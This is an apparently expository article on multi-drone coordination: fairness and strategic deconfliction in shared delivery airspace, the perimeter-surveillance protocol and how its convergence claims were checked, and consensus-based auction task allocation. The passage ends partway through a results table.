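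Regulators would first have to decide what they mean by fair. Suppose they could divide a busy hour between companies A and B in three ways, allowing them ten and two deliveries, seven and four, or five and five. The 10–2 split produces the most deliveries. The 5–5 split is best under egalitarian welfare, which counts only the worst-off company's deliveries. Under proportional fairness, the 7–4 split is best, because with either alternative one company would lose a larger percentage than the other gained. Moving to 10–2 would give A 43% more and B 50% less, and moving to 5–5 would give B 25% more and A 29% less. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* discusses both fairness measures and concludes that the regulator must choose.

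An auction would make A pay for its large box, which should discourage padding. But a rich company could outbid a poor one for airspace that the poor one needs more.

Another possibility is to compensate operators for detours over time. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) notes that any method based on priorities makes one aircraft deviate further than another, and that changing priorities during a flight may be unsafe. It suggests adjusting them between flights according to how far each aircraft has already had to deviate, but does not study this approach. The idea resembles the tokens that let a delayed car eventually change lanes. Here, though, a company might exaggerate its detours to earn priority.

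With negotiation, B could ask A to shrink its box. The shared directory would make such a deal safer than one made by radio, because if B had to wait until A's smaller plan appeared there, a lost message would only leave B's drone on the ground. It is harder to give A a good reason to agree. If B paid for the space, A would profit from reserving airspace it never needed.

### Keeping one set of records

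Two companies can also file overlapping plans at the same moment, much like vehicles that replan simultaneously by radio, but the directory handles one filing before the other. Every plan has a version number that changes whenever the plan does, and a service must supply the current numbers for all nearby plans when it files.

If the directory records A's plan first, it rejects B's filing for lacking A's version number and identifies the plan that B missed. B then fetches that plan and checks again. The version number shows that B's service has the current data, but not that it compared the volumes correctly, so a faulty service could probably still file a plan that overlaps another.

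The method also needs every service to use the same directory. Rios (2024), a NASA engineer, explains in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* that several organisations run synchronised copies, partly to avoid choosing a single company as host. The copies use one distributed database, and a service should get the same answer from any of them. Linking two separate directories would be riskier, and Rios compares it to two prisoners playing chess from different cells, calling out their moves and each keeping his own board.

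If one copy of the directory fails, services can switch to another. If all copies fail, a service cannot find its neighbours' plans, so it cannot properly accept a new flight plan. Flights that have not started should therefore stay on the ground, which prevents deliveries but does not reduce safety. Drones already in the air keep their reserved volumes, but their operators may not learn that another drone has strayed.

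A single company's service can also fail. Under F3548, if a service is marked as down and does not respond, the others give its Accepted plans the lowest priority and may plan through them. This is reasonable because those drones have not taken off and cannot start their flights while their service is down. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, US services will not be marked as down, so a company whose service stops responding presumably keeps its airspace reserved. Like explicit release at a junction, this avoids a collision at the risk of blocking others unnecessarily.

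The FAA's slides for the operators' consortium warn that strategic deconfliction may fail if someone alters plan data, deliberately or by accident.

### Flights that do not go to plan

A conflict-free plan protects a drone only while the drone follows it. If a drone leaves its planned volumes, under F3548 the service marks the plan "Nonconforming" and adds a new volume covering where the drone is likely to go. This volume may overlap other plans because it is meant to describe what is happening. The service warns nearby operators, who decide for themselves what to do.

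If the drone gets back inside its plan, the service removes the extra volume and the plan returns to Activated. If the drone stays outside too long, or the operator loses control of it, the plan becomes "Contingent". The plan can then only end, and the service replaces all its volumes with an estimate of where the drone may go. In the worst case, the estimate covers everywhere the drone could reach on its remaining battery.

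The first American services did not include these live warnings. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA reserved the Nonconforming and Contingent states for a separate monitoring role and told services not to use them for strategic conflict detection. Services had to check afterwards whether an operator's drones strayed outside their volumes too often. That check can show that a company's volumes are too small, but it comes too late to warn B that A's drone is heading towards it.

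F3548 does not cover drones that do not take part in the system, and covers crewed aircraft only where an authority has published a volume of airspace for them. ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often flights go wrong.

Coordinating flight plans can greatly reduce collisions only if nearly all drones take part. If 90% take part and drones meet at random, both drones are in the system in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of encounters. Even perfect planning would not prevent collisions in the other 19%, so it could reduce collisions by a factor of about five at most. A hundredfold reduction would require about 99.5% of drones to take part.

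### Testing services against each other

Competing companies write their own software, so two services could each follow the standard as their engineers understand it and still fail to work together. The InterUSS Platform, an open-source project that the Linux Foundation has hosted since 2019, provides automated tests to catch such failures. In one test, a program files a plan, then tries to file an overlapping one without the first plan's version number. The directory must reject the second plan and identify the first as the reason.

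The FAA requires a report from an accepted test system before it approves a service for conflict detection. It also asks how services can test new software against one another before deploying it. According to CANSO, the association of air navigation service providers, authorities can use the InterUSS tests to admit new services and to monitor them continuously. These tests are good at finding mismatched software, but they cannot show how a drone will behave in a gust or whether a company reserves more airspace than it needs.

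### Shared airspace over Dallas

The FAA announced on 30 July 2024 that it had authorised Wing and Zipline to fly deliveries in the same airspace near Dallas, the first such approval for commercial drones in the US (FAA, 2024). Wing and another company, Flytrex, began coordinating there in May 2025.

According to Flytrex figures reported in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026), Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at two sites in January and February 2026, with no conflicts. At one site, Wing's base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

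These figures show that rival operators can run the system every day. They are weaker evidence of safety, because they come from a participant and do not include how close the drones came to each other. Even if "no conflicts" means that no drones came dangerously close, 8,000 flights could pass without an incident when the true rate is one incident in about 2,700 flights.

The delivery-drone crashes in recent news reports involved obstacles on the ground, not another company's drone. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona within minutes of each other (Ryan, *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*). In November 2026, another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit, and federal regulators are investigating (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). Comparing flight plans does not reveal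 an unreported crane, but the second drone in Arizona might have avoided the crane if the surrounding airspace had been closed immediately after the first crash.

### Rules still on the way

American companies have relied on individual approvals to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. The FAA proposed a general rule on 7 August 2025. Part 108 would govern the flights, and Part 146 would govern the outside services that support them, such as those that compare flight plans (AIN, 2026).

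The FAA reopened public comments on its proposed Part 108 rule in January 2026, partly over who should give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. The agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July. In early December, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule was still under review, with a legal deadline of 7 December. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, a Department of Transportation official said the department had taken its time partly to avoid tying the rule to particular technologies.

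The EU's U-space regulation has applied since January 2023. In airspace that a member state designates as U-space, drones need a flight authorisation from a service provider. Providers put special operations such as police flights first and handle requests of equal priority in order of arrival, so operators there also have an incentive to file early. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* notes that the EU's guidance lists F3548 as a possible way to comply. U-space is taking longer to put into practice, and an industry task force has drawn up priorities for speeding this up.

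## Drones dividing a perimeter between them

Drones watching the edge of a forest fire may not have a shared directory for comparing plans, as delivery companies can, because the drones can be out of radio range of one another most of the time. Unlike rival companies, they have no reason to claim more than their share. But each drone may have out-of-date information about how long the edge is and how many drones are still flying. If they disagree about who watches what, they may leave part of the edge unwatched.

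Kingston, Beard and Holt (2008), in *Decentralized Perimeter Surveillance Using a Team of UAVs*, designed a protocol for dividing a perimeter between drones and tested it in simulation and on hardware. They also argued that the drones always settle into an even division within a fixed time. One step of that argument was wrong, but nobody noticed for about ten years. Researchers have since applied several verification methods to the protocol, so it is a good case for comparing the methods.

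### Meeting, escorting and separating

The protocol treats the perimeter as a line with a left end and a right end. All the drones fly along it at the same speed, and two drones can exchange information only when they meet. Each drone stores four estimates, any of which may be wrong:

- *a*, the position of the left end
- *ℓ*, the number of drones to its left
- *b*, the position of the right end
- *m*, the number of drones to its right

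A drone divides the line it believes in equally among the drones it believes in. Its own segment therefore has length (*b* − *a*) / (*ℓ* + *m* + 1) and starts *ℓ* of these lengths to the right of *a*. It then follows four rules:

1. At an end of the line, it records the end's true position, sets the number of drones beyond it to zero and turns round.
2. When two drones meet, the left one copies the other's estimates about the right side, adding one to the number of drones. The right one does the same for the left side. They now agree on where the boundary between their segments lies, and they escort each other there.
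3. At the boundary they separate, and each flies back into its own segment.
4. Otherwise, a drone flies straight on, even past the end of its own segment.

This is a very simple negotiation about goals. Both drones calculate the boundary with the same formula, so neither can refuse it, but the boundary they agree on may be in the wrong place. Rule 4 prevents deadlock because no drone ever waits for another.

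Suppose four drones watch a 6-kilometre fence, each covering a 1.5-kilometre segment at 1 kilometre a minute. Drone 4 then leaves from the right-hand end to refuel, and the others do not know it has gone.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Drone 4 leaves. Drone 1 is at the left end, flying right. Drones 2 and 3 separate at 3 km |
| 1.5 | Drones 1 and 2 meet at 1.5 km and separate as usual. Drone 3 reaches 4.5 km, meets nobody and flies on |
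| 3 | Drone 3 reaches the right end and records that no drone is beyond it |
| 4.5 | Drones 2 and 3 meet at 4.5 km and fly left to their new boundary |
| 5 | Drones 2 and 3 separate at 4 km |
| 6 | Drones 1 and 2 meet at 3 km and fly left to their new boundary |
| 7 | Drones 1 and 2 separate at 2 km |

Before minute 3, drone 3 counted two drones to its left and one to its right, so it calculated a segment length of 6/4 = 1.5 kilometres, from kilometre 3 to kilometre 4.5. With no drones to its right, the length becomes 6/3 = 2 kilometres and the segment runs from kilometre 4 to kilometre 6. Drone 2 gets the corrected number at minute 4.5 and drone 1 at minute 6. From minute 7, each drone stays in its own 2-kilometre segment.

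### Two deadlines and a gap in coverage

The natural unit of time is one traverse, the time a single drone needs to fly the whole line (6 minutes in the example). Kingston and colleagues made two claims, which Avigad and van Doorn (2021), in *Progress on a perimeter surveillance problem*, call conjectures:

- Whatever the drones believe at the start, all of them have correct estimates within 3 traverses.
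- Once all the estimates are correct, the drones are synchronised within 2 more, meaning that each stays in its own segment from then on.

Together, the claims promise convergence within 5 traverses, or 30 minutes for the fence. This is a liveness property with a deadline.

The deadline matters because an unsettled team watches the fence unevenly. Three settled drones visit every point at least once every 4 minutes, but in the example drone 1 is at the left end at minute 3 and does not return until minute 9. The gap is longest when the drones bunch together. If all three start at the left end and fly right, even with correct estimates, no drone returns there for about 12 minutes. Adding drones does not shorten this gap. Twenty settled drones would visit every point at least every 36 seconds, but if they were bunched together, they could still leave the left end unwatched for 12 minutes.

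Any change to the perimeter or the team can start the process again. If a fire changes shape every 20 minutes and the drones need up to 30 minutes to adjust, they may never settle. Kingston and colleagues wanted to know how this protocol performs when the perimeter and team change, not how to make the drones settle as fast as possible. Avigad and van Doorn point out that the drones would settle sooner if they all flew to the left end and then to the right.

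Information spreads slowly even in a team that has settled into its patrol. *Stochastic strategies for patrolling a terrain with a synchronized multi-robot system* (2022) assesses patrols partly by broadcast time, the expected time for one robot's message to reach all the others. If drone 1 sees an intruder at the left end of the fence, it tells drone 2 after 2 minutes, and drone 2 tells drone 3 after another 2 minutes.

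### A near miss at both ends

The argument for 3 traverses rested on a supposed worst case. All the drones start near the left end and fly right, so the last drone finds the right end after about 1 traverse. It turns round and quickly passes this information to the others, and they all fly left. Because some of them have wrong estimates about the left side, they turn back just before they reach the left end, at about 2 traverses. Drone 1 does find the left end, but that information takes another traverse to reach the last drone.

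In 2019, Davis, Humphrey and Kingston (one of the original three) checked this with a model checker called AGREE. It found starting positions, directions and beliefs that would make three drones miss the deadline. One of the shorter counterexamples took 3.0129 traverses, just over the limit. The researchers then raised the deadline step by step and found counterexamples up to 3½ traverses. The original argument did not cover the case where drones turn back just short of both ends, one after the other, because they believe both ends are further away than they are. Drones could have this false belief after the perimeter suddenly shrinks.

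Avigad and van Doorn later built a slightly worse case from the same idea. The line runs from 0 to 1, but drone 1 estimates that the left end is at −1.96, and drones 2 and 3 estimate that the right end is at 1.98. Drones 1 and 2 each estimate that there are 100 drones on either side of them. A drone that estimates equal numbers on both sides calculates a segment in the middle of its estimated line, so false ends can put a boundary almost anywhere.

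| Time (traverses) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | All three drones start within 0.01 of the left end and fly right, drones 2 and 3 together |
| 0.98 | Drones 2 and 3 separate just short of the right end. Drone 3 goes on to find it, but drone 2 turns back |
| 0.99 | Drone 2 meets drone 1. Between false ends at −1.96 and 1.98, they calculate a boundary at 0.01 |
| 1.97 | Drones 1 and 2 separate just short of the left end. Drone 1 goes on to find it. Drone 2 turns back, meets drone 3 and learns the position of the right end. They calculate a boundary at 0.97 |
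| 2.93 | Drones 2 and 3 separate at 0.97. Drone 2 turns back and meets drone 1, and both now have correct estimates |
| 3.57 | Drones 1 and 2 separate at their true boundary, ⅓ |
| 3.60 | Drone 2 meets drone 3, which finally gets correct estimates for the left side |
| 3.90 | Drones 2 and 3 separate at ⅔, and the division is stable |

For the 6-kilometre fence, this takes about 23 minutes. A drone reaches the left end only at about minutes 12 and 23, because all three drones spend most of that time flying back and forth close together.

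If the drones start with even higher estimates of the number of other drones, the times approach 3⅔ traverses for correct estimates and 4 for a stable division. For *n* ≥ 3 drones, Avigad and van Doorn's construction gets arbitrarily close to 4 − 1/*n* and 5 − 3/*n* traverses, which are 3.95 and 4.85 for twenty drones. The claim that estimates are correct within 3 traverses is therefore false for every team of three or more, but nobody has yet refuted the claim that the division is stable within 5. Two drones always have correct estimates by time 2 and a stable division by 2½.

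### What the model checker could not settle

AGREE needed fixed limits on everything in the model, so Davis and colleagues let each drone believe there were at most 20 others on either side. With that limit, they showed that three drones always have correct estimates within 3⅔ traverses and are synchronised within 4⅓. In an earlier version with a limit of 3, the drones had correct estimates within 3⅓ traverses. The result depended on how wrong the drones could be, so the researchers could not conclude that 3⅔ holds without a limit.

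The check also handled very few drones. For the general problem, checking three drones took days on 80 processor cores, and checking four was infeasible. The problem is much simpler if the drones start with correct estimates. In that case, a laptop checked each team of up to four drones in less than ten minutes and a team of five overnight, but six drones took about 20 days on a computer with 40 cores. All these teams met the deadline of 2 traverses, but the results do not cover a team of seven.

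### Why correct estimates lead to a stable division

Avigad and van Doorn proved the second claim for any number of drones and shortened the deadline slightly to 2 − 1/*n*. Kingston and colleagues had already given a short argument that the drones eventually settle, but the deadline it implies grows with the number of drones.

In the new proof, a drone is left synchronised if it will never again fly to the left of its own segment. Each segment has length 1/*n*, and a drone takes 1/*n* of a traverse to fly it.

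1. Every pair of neighbours has met by time 1. At worst they start side by side and fly apart, and each turns round at an end of the line if not before. By the time they meet, they have flown at most two lengths of the line between them, so at most one each.
2. Drone 1 is left synchronised from the start, because the line ends where its segment does.
3. Suppose drone *j* is left synchronised and separates from its right-hand neighbour at their boundary. Drone *j* flies left for exactly one segment and turns. The neighbour flies right for at least one segment, because under the rules a drone flying right can turn only at its right boundary or beyond. The neighbour therefore comes back no sooner than drone *j*, and they meet at their boundary or to the right of it. They fly to the boundary, separate, and the same thing happens again. So the neighbour is left synchronised too.
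4. Once two neighbours have met, the right one becomes left synchronised at most 1/*n* after the left one. If drone *j* is flying left alone, it has already separated from its neighbour at the boundary, and step 3 applies. If it is flying left with its neighbour, they are on their way to the boundary. If it is flying right, it will reach the boundary within 1/*n*, and its neighbour will be there or further right.
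5. Drone 2 is therefore left synchronised by 1 + 1/*n*, drone 3 by 1 + 2/*n*, and drone *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 2 − 1/*n*. The mirror image of the argument covers the right side.

For three drones on the fence, this gives 1⅔ traverses, or 10 minutes. No smaller limit would be correct, because the bunched start described earlier comes arbitrarily close to it. Kingston and colleagues had identified that start as the worst case, so their intuition about the second claim was right.

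Avigad and van Doorn also proved that if every drone starts with wrong estimates, the team takes at most 1 − 1/*n* to settle after the last correction. The drones partly settle while their estimates are still wrong.

### The part still open

No one has proved a limit, independent of the number of drones, on how long the first phase takes to get from arbitrary beliefs to correct estimates. A large team might keep regrouping and turning back just short of the ends, perhaps *n* times, before every drone has correct estimates.

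Avigad and van Doorn give a partial argument against this. When a drone believes there are many others on both sides, the boundary it calculates is close to the centre of mass of two weights, 1/*ℓ* at the believed left end and 1/*m* at the believed right end.

Three groups of drones using only their original false estimates cannot all turn back near the right end, then near the left end, then near the right end again. Let L1 and L2 be the left-hand weights of groups 1 and 2, and R2 and R3 the right-hand weights of groups 2 and 3. The turns near the right end require L2 to balance with R2 there, and L1 with R3. The turns near the left end require L1 to balance with R2 there, and L2 with R3. Both pairings use the same four weights, which have a single centre of mass and so cannot balance near both ends.

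However, the calculation leaves out the drone's own segment, the "+ 1" in the formula. Avigad and van Doorn found an example with five drones in which the corresponding statement is false once that segment is included, so the simplified argument does not work as a proof. The example does not show that the delay can grow without limit, because its drones still need only about 4 − 1/5 traverses to get correct estimates.

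### Making the proof exact enough for a computer

Greve, Davis and Humphrey (2022), in *A Mechanized Proof of Bounded Convergence Time*, translated the proof for drones with correct estimates into the logic of ACL2, a theorem prover. Avigad and van Doorn's definitions were clear enough for a human reader, but they depend on a drone's past ("have met") and its whole future ("never again"). A computer can handle conditions much more easily if they depend only on the current positions and directions of a drone and its neighbours.

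The team found such conditions after long discussions with Avigad and van Doorn. A drone is left synchronised if the midpoint between it and its left neighbour is on or to the right of their shared boundary, and if its left neighbour is flying right whenever the drone is flying left alone. The midpoint matters because two drones flying towards each other at equal speed meet there. The team then had to prove that a drone stays left synchronised once it becomes so, which depends on the drones having met.

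Turning also caused trouble because it takes no time in the model. At the instant a drone turns, the statement "the drone is flying left" can be both true and false. A human reader would probably overlook this, but the definitions had to remain correct at that instant.

The machine-checked proof by Greve and colleagues still relies on one assumption, that the drones do not turn or meet infinitely often in a finite time. The model jumps from one turn or meeting to the next, so if this happened, the calculation would never finish. Avigad and van Doorn had already argued by hand that it cannot happen. If one drone turned infinitely often within a very short time, its neighbours would have to do so as well, and so would theirs, all the way to both ends of the line. But the drones cannot all be that close to one another and to both ends.

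The finished proof has about 11,000 lines, covers any number of drones, and takes about 30 minutes to check on a standard laptop. Checking it takes much less computing than the model checker used for six drones, but the half hour does not include writing the proof. Greve and colleagues list a time limit for the general problem as future work in their slides from May 2022, and no proof of such a limit seems to have been published since.

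### What each method caught

Extensive simulations in 2008 supported the false claim. A counterexample requires beliefs that turn the drones back just short of one end of the perimeter and then just short of the other, and random errors would rarely produce that combination. A run that took 3.01 traverses might also look like a rounding error. Three or more drones did meet at once in the simulations, and the programmers gave the simulated drones a way to handle this, but the published protocol did not include one.

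The peer reviewers also missed the mistake. By the time the model checker found it, the article had close to 200 citations. Most of the people citing it were probably using the protocol or comparing it with their own, so they had little reason to check the proof.

Model checking found the error, and its counterexample showed what was missing from the original argument. Just writing the model exposed smaller problems. One formula in the article allowed for changes at the right end of the perimeter but not at the left, and Davis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what three drones should do when they meet. It helped that Kingston was on the team and could explain what he had meant.

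Theorem proving extended the positive result for correct estimates from six drones to any number, but it would have been a slow way to discover that the claim of 3 traverses was false. A failed proof attempt does not show whether the claim is wrong or a proof has yet to be found. Errors can also recur in proofs by hand. Avigad and van Doorn found their short argument by simplifying a longer one, which they then discovered was incorrect. For a new protocol, it therefore makes sense to run a model checker on two or three vehicles before spending months on a general proof.

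### What the model leaves out

All these results, including the counterexamples, are for points moving on a line. Two drones meet when they are in exactly the same place, and then fly together to their boundary. Greve and colleagues note that real drones would have to keep apart by flying at different heights. The protocol does not set these heights, so the drones need a separate method of collision avoidance, which has to work best when they are bunched together.

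Real drones also need time to turn. A fixed-wing drone that flies at 1 kilometre a minute and turns in a radius of 50 metres needs about 9 seconds for a half circle. This hardly matters when its segment is 2 kilometres long. But if twenty drones share the fence, each segment takes 18 seconds to fly, so a turn adds about 50% to that time and the proved time limits no longer apply.

Step 3 of the proof depends on equal speeds. Suppose drone 2 flies 10% faster than drone 1 and meets drone 3 exactly at their shared boundary. Drone 2 then reaches its boundary with drone 1 first, flies on, and meets drone 1 about 190 metres inside drone 1's segment. The two escort each other back to the boundary, so the harm is small, but drone 2 never becomes synchronised as the proof defines it.

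When drones fly at different speeds, giving each its own segment may not be the best plan. *Optimal strategies for patrolling fences* (Haeupler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) studies how long a line a team can patrol if every point needs a visit at least once per unit of time. If each drone flies up and down its own segment, the length is half the sum of their speeds. Researchers have found strategies that raise this fraction and conjectured that the best possible value approaches two thirds. Haeupler and colleagues proved the first upper limits below 1 on this fraction.

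The protocol can cope with a drone that disappears, as the refuelling example shows, but after each loss the remaining drones may need the full time again to settle on a new division of the perimeter. A drone that keeps flying after its radio fails is harder to deal with, because its neighbours can no longer exchange estimates with it and it is still in their way.

The drones also accept whatever a neighbour reports. If drone 2 reported nine drones to its right instead of one, drone 1 would calculate a segment of 545 metres instead of 2 kilometres. Drone 1 would still fly past that boundary whenever drone 2 failed to meet it there, which would limit the effect of the false report. But neither the proofs nor the model checking covers a drone that keeps giving false reports, whether through a fault or an attack.

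## Allocating surveillance tasks by auction

The perimeter drones use a formula to divide their line equally among themselves. This suits identical drones on a line, but the areas that need watching are often scattered, and one drone may be closer or have more battery than another. In an auction, each drone calculates how well it could watch an area and bids that value, and the highest bidder gets the job. The winning bid acts as a commitment, because the other drones leave that area alone.

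### The contract net

The computer scientist Reid Smith described the basic form, the contract net, in 1980. One member of the team acts as manager for a task, and the others are possible contractors:

1. The manager announces the task and a deadline for bids.
2. Each contractor that could do the task sends a bid.
3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder.
4. The contractor does the task and reports back.

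Any member can be a manager, and a contractor can divide its task and announce the parts.

The manager is the weak point. If it crashes after announcing a task, the task goes unawarded. Drones outside its radio range cannot bid. If the award message is lost, the manager records a drone as the contractor, but that drone never sets off.

### Bidding without a manager

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the manager. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, every drone runs the auction on board and compares its results with those of the drones in radio range. Each drone stores:

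- its bundle, the areas it currently holds, in the order it added them
- its path, the same areas in the order it would fly to them
- a list of winners, with the highest bidder it knows of for each area
- a list of those winners' bids
- time stamps showing how recent its information about each other drone is

The drones alternate between two phases. In the bundle-building phase, a drone calculates the marginal value of each remaining area, which is how much the area would add to the total score of the drone's path. Among the areas where this value is higher than the bid on its list, the drone adds the one with the highest value to its bundle. It repeats this until the bundle is full or it can't beat any more bids.

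The drones build their bundles without communicating, so the bundles often overlap. In the second phase, neighbours exchange lists to resolve the conflicts. For each area, the receiving drone copies the sender's entry, keeps its own or clears it. These are the main rules:

- If the sender claims the area with a higher bid than the receiver has on record, the receiver copies the entry.
- If the receiver already lists the sender as the winner, it copies the sender's current bid even if that bid has fallen.
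- If both list the same third drone, the one with more recent information about that drone is right.
- If each lists the other as the winner, the receiver clears its entry, since otherwise neither would watch the area.

Drones break ties by ID number. A drone that loses an area also releases every area it added afterwards, because it calculated their values assuming it would also visit the lost area.

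### Three drones and four areas

Suppose drones A, B and C must divide four areas, with each drone taking at most two. B can communicate with A and C, but A and C are out of range of each other. The table gives each drone's score for an area if the drone has no other area. An area is worth 10 points less to a drone that already has one, because the drone will visit it less often.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
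|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 55 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 70 | 50 |

In round 1, drone A adds area 2 with a score of 45, then area 1 with a score of 40 − 10 = 30. The other drones do the same calculation with their own scores.

| Round | A's bids | B's bids | C's bids | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Area 2: 45, area 1: 30 | Area 2: 60, area 3: 45 | Area 3: 70, area 4: 40 | A loses area 2 to B and releases area 1. B loses area 3 to C |
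| 2 | Area 1: 40, area 4: 15 | Area 2: 60 | Area 3: 70, area 4: 40 | A learns of C's bids through B and loses area 4 |
| 3 | Area 1: 40 | Area 2: 60 | Area 3: 70, area 4: 40 | C learns that A's bid for area 1 is now 40. All the lists match |

A raises its bid for area 1 from 30 to 40 in round 2 because area 1 is now first in its bundle. If A had kept the old bid, a drone that valued the area at 35 could have taken it. A also bids for area 4 in that round because C's higher bid has so far reached only B.

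The final total is 40 + 60 + 70 + 40 = 210 points. No other division scores higher, since each area goes to the drone with the highest score for it and one drone has to take two areas.

### Cutting one link

Now suppose the link between B and C fails before the auction starts. C receives nothing and keeps areas 3 and 4. A still loses area 2 to B, then takes area 1 for 40 and area 4 for 15. B keeps areas 2 and 3 because it never receives C's bid of 70. A and B agree with each other, but B and C both watch area 3, and A and C both watch area 4.

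A link failure after the auction can instead leave an area unwatched. If C runs low on battery and gives up area 4 but its message can't reach the others, they still list C as the winner with a bid of 40. Neither A nor B can beat that bid, so no vehicle watches area 4.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Choi and colleagues prove that the drones settle on an assignment in which no two hold the same area. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) restates the conditions for this result. The network must be connected and must not change, the drones must exchange lists in synchronised rounds, and the scores must have diminishing marginal value, which means that an area's value to a drone never rises when the drone adds other areas. The 10-point deduction satisfies this last condition.

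Under these conditions, the auction ends within *N* × *D* rounds. *N* is the smaller of two numbers: the number of areas and the total number of places in the drones' bundles. *D* is the largest number of radio links that a message must cross between any two drones. In the example, *N* is 4 and *D* is 2, so the limit is eight rounds, though the drones needed only three.

The final score is also at least half of the best possible. The auction gives the same result as a single planner that repeatedly picks the highest remaining bid. If each drone may take only one area, each pick rules out at most two pairings from the best plan, the one with that drone and the one with that area. Neither can be worth more than the pick, or the planner would have chosen it first, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much as the auction's plan. The argument extends to bundles because of diminishing marginal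 value.

The auction can come close to this limit. Suppose A scores 50 for area 1 and 49 for area 2, while B scores 49 for area 1 and 0 for area 2. A takes area 1, B gets area 2, and the total is 50. Swapping the areas would give 98.

Some later methods have stronger guarantees. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes a decentralised algorithm for scores with diminishing returns. It guarantees 63% of the best possible score if an extra task never lowers the total, and 37% if it can.

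All these guarantees concern the total score, so they are useful only to the extent that the score reflects the team's goal. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites work showing that the bundle algorithm's standard scores do not naturally suit minimising the team's total travel.

### Bids that never settle

Diminishing value is a natural assumption when extra work causes delay, but it fails when one job makes another easier. Suppose areas 1 and 2 lie along the same valley, so a drone can cover both in one pass. Drone A scores 12 for area 1 alone, 10 for area 2 alone and 42 for the pair. Drone B scores 10 for area 1 alone, 12 for area 2 alone and 42 for the pair. Adding a second area is then worth 30 or 32 to either drone, compared with 10 or 12 for the first.

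| Round | A's bids | B's bids | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Area 1: 12, area 2: 30 | Area 2: 12, area 1: 30 | Each loses the area it added first and releases the other |
| 2 | Area 2: 10, area 1: 32 | Area 1: 10, area 2: 32 | The same happens again |
| 3 | Area 1: 12 | Area 2: 12 | No conflict, but each learns that the other's bid has fallen to 12 |
| 4 | Area 1: 12, area 2: 30 | Area 2: 12, area 1: 30 | As in round 1 |

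The drones have a workable division in round 3, but each can then outbid the other, and they repeat the same three rounds forever.

*An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (2014) reports the same weakness. Alloy is a tool that searches every case of a model up to a chosen size. In the model, the bidders always reached agreement unless the scores broke the diminishing-value condition and bidders also released and rebid on everything they had added after a lost item. Releasing these items keeps bids accurate, but in this case it also prolongs the cycle of rebidding.

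One remedy is to cap each bid at the lowest bid already in the drone's bundle. Both drones then bid 12 for both areas. If A wins ties, it gets the whole valley, which is the best result. However, a capped bid can be lower than what an area is worth, so the guarantee of at least half the optimum no longer applies.

### Wrong bids

The bundle algorithm does not check whether bids are correct. In the four-area example, if B has area 1 in the wrong place on its map, it might score the area at 80 instead of 20. B then wins area 1 for 80 and area 2 for 50. C wins the other two areas, and A, which should have had area 1, gets nothing. The true total falls from 210 to 180, but the bids add up to 240, so the plan looks better than the correct one. The drones still settle on a plan without conflicts, so the convergence guarantee does not help detect the mistake.

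Since teammates share a goal, a wrong bid would normally come from a fault, but an attacker who controls a drone could also make it bid wrongly on purpose. The Alloy study found that a malicious bidder can block the auction by continuing to bid on items it has already lost.

The other drones could check whether a bid is physically plausible. If B reports its position and speed, A can calculate the earliest time B could reach area 1 and reject a score that implies an earlier arrival. This check takes more messages and computing, and it would not catch a false report about B's camera. The drones need different protocols to reach agreement when some of them lie consistently.

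### Winners that disappear

When a drone crashes after winning, its bids stay on the other drones' lists. If C crashes in the first example, A and B cannot beat its recorded bids of 70 and 40, so areas 3 and 4 stay unwatched even though A and B each have room for another area.

The usual remedy is for each drone to send a regular "still here" message, and for the others to clear its bids if they hear nothing within a time limit. In the example, B would then take area 3 for 45 and A would take area 4 for 15. Suppose each drone sends the message once a second, the limit is ten seconds, and messages are lost independently. If one in ten is lost, a false alarm is extremely unlikely. If half are lost, ten losses in a row will happen once or twice an hour on each link. A longer limit makes false alarms rarer but leaves the areas unwatched for longer after a real crash.

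An uncertain drone should wait at a crossing, but in surveillance it should probably take the area, because a missed visit may let a fire spread, while a duplicate visit wastes battery. Two drones may then be in the same area at once, so they need a way to avoid each other that works even when their radio link fails.

Teams could also put two drones on each important area. If one crashed silently, the other would still be in place, but the team would need about twice as many drones. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extension of the bundle algorithm for tasks that need more than one vehicle.

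Sending fewer messages can make crashes harder to notice. In the event-driven version of the algorithm, drones broadcast only when they have something new to report. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* reports that this version reduces communication by 52% and produces equally good allocations. But when a drone is silent, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or just has nothing to report, so they would still need some regular messages.

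### Measuring the effect of lost messages

Drones on a real mission can't always exchange lists at the same time. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends the asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm to handle problems that arise in real time.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares this version with five other methods in simulation. In one experiment, four robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before setting off. A plan was valid if every target appeared exactly once, and stable if it stayed the same for three checks in a row and then for ten more rounds. Each attempt lasted at most 500 rounds. The table shows how many of 100 attempts succeeded with five of the methods.

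| Method | No messages lost: valid / stable | Half of messages lost: valid / stable |
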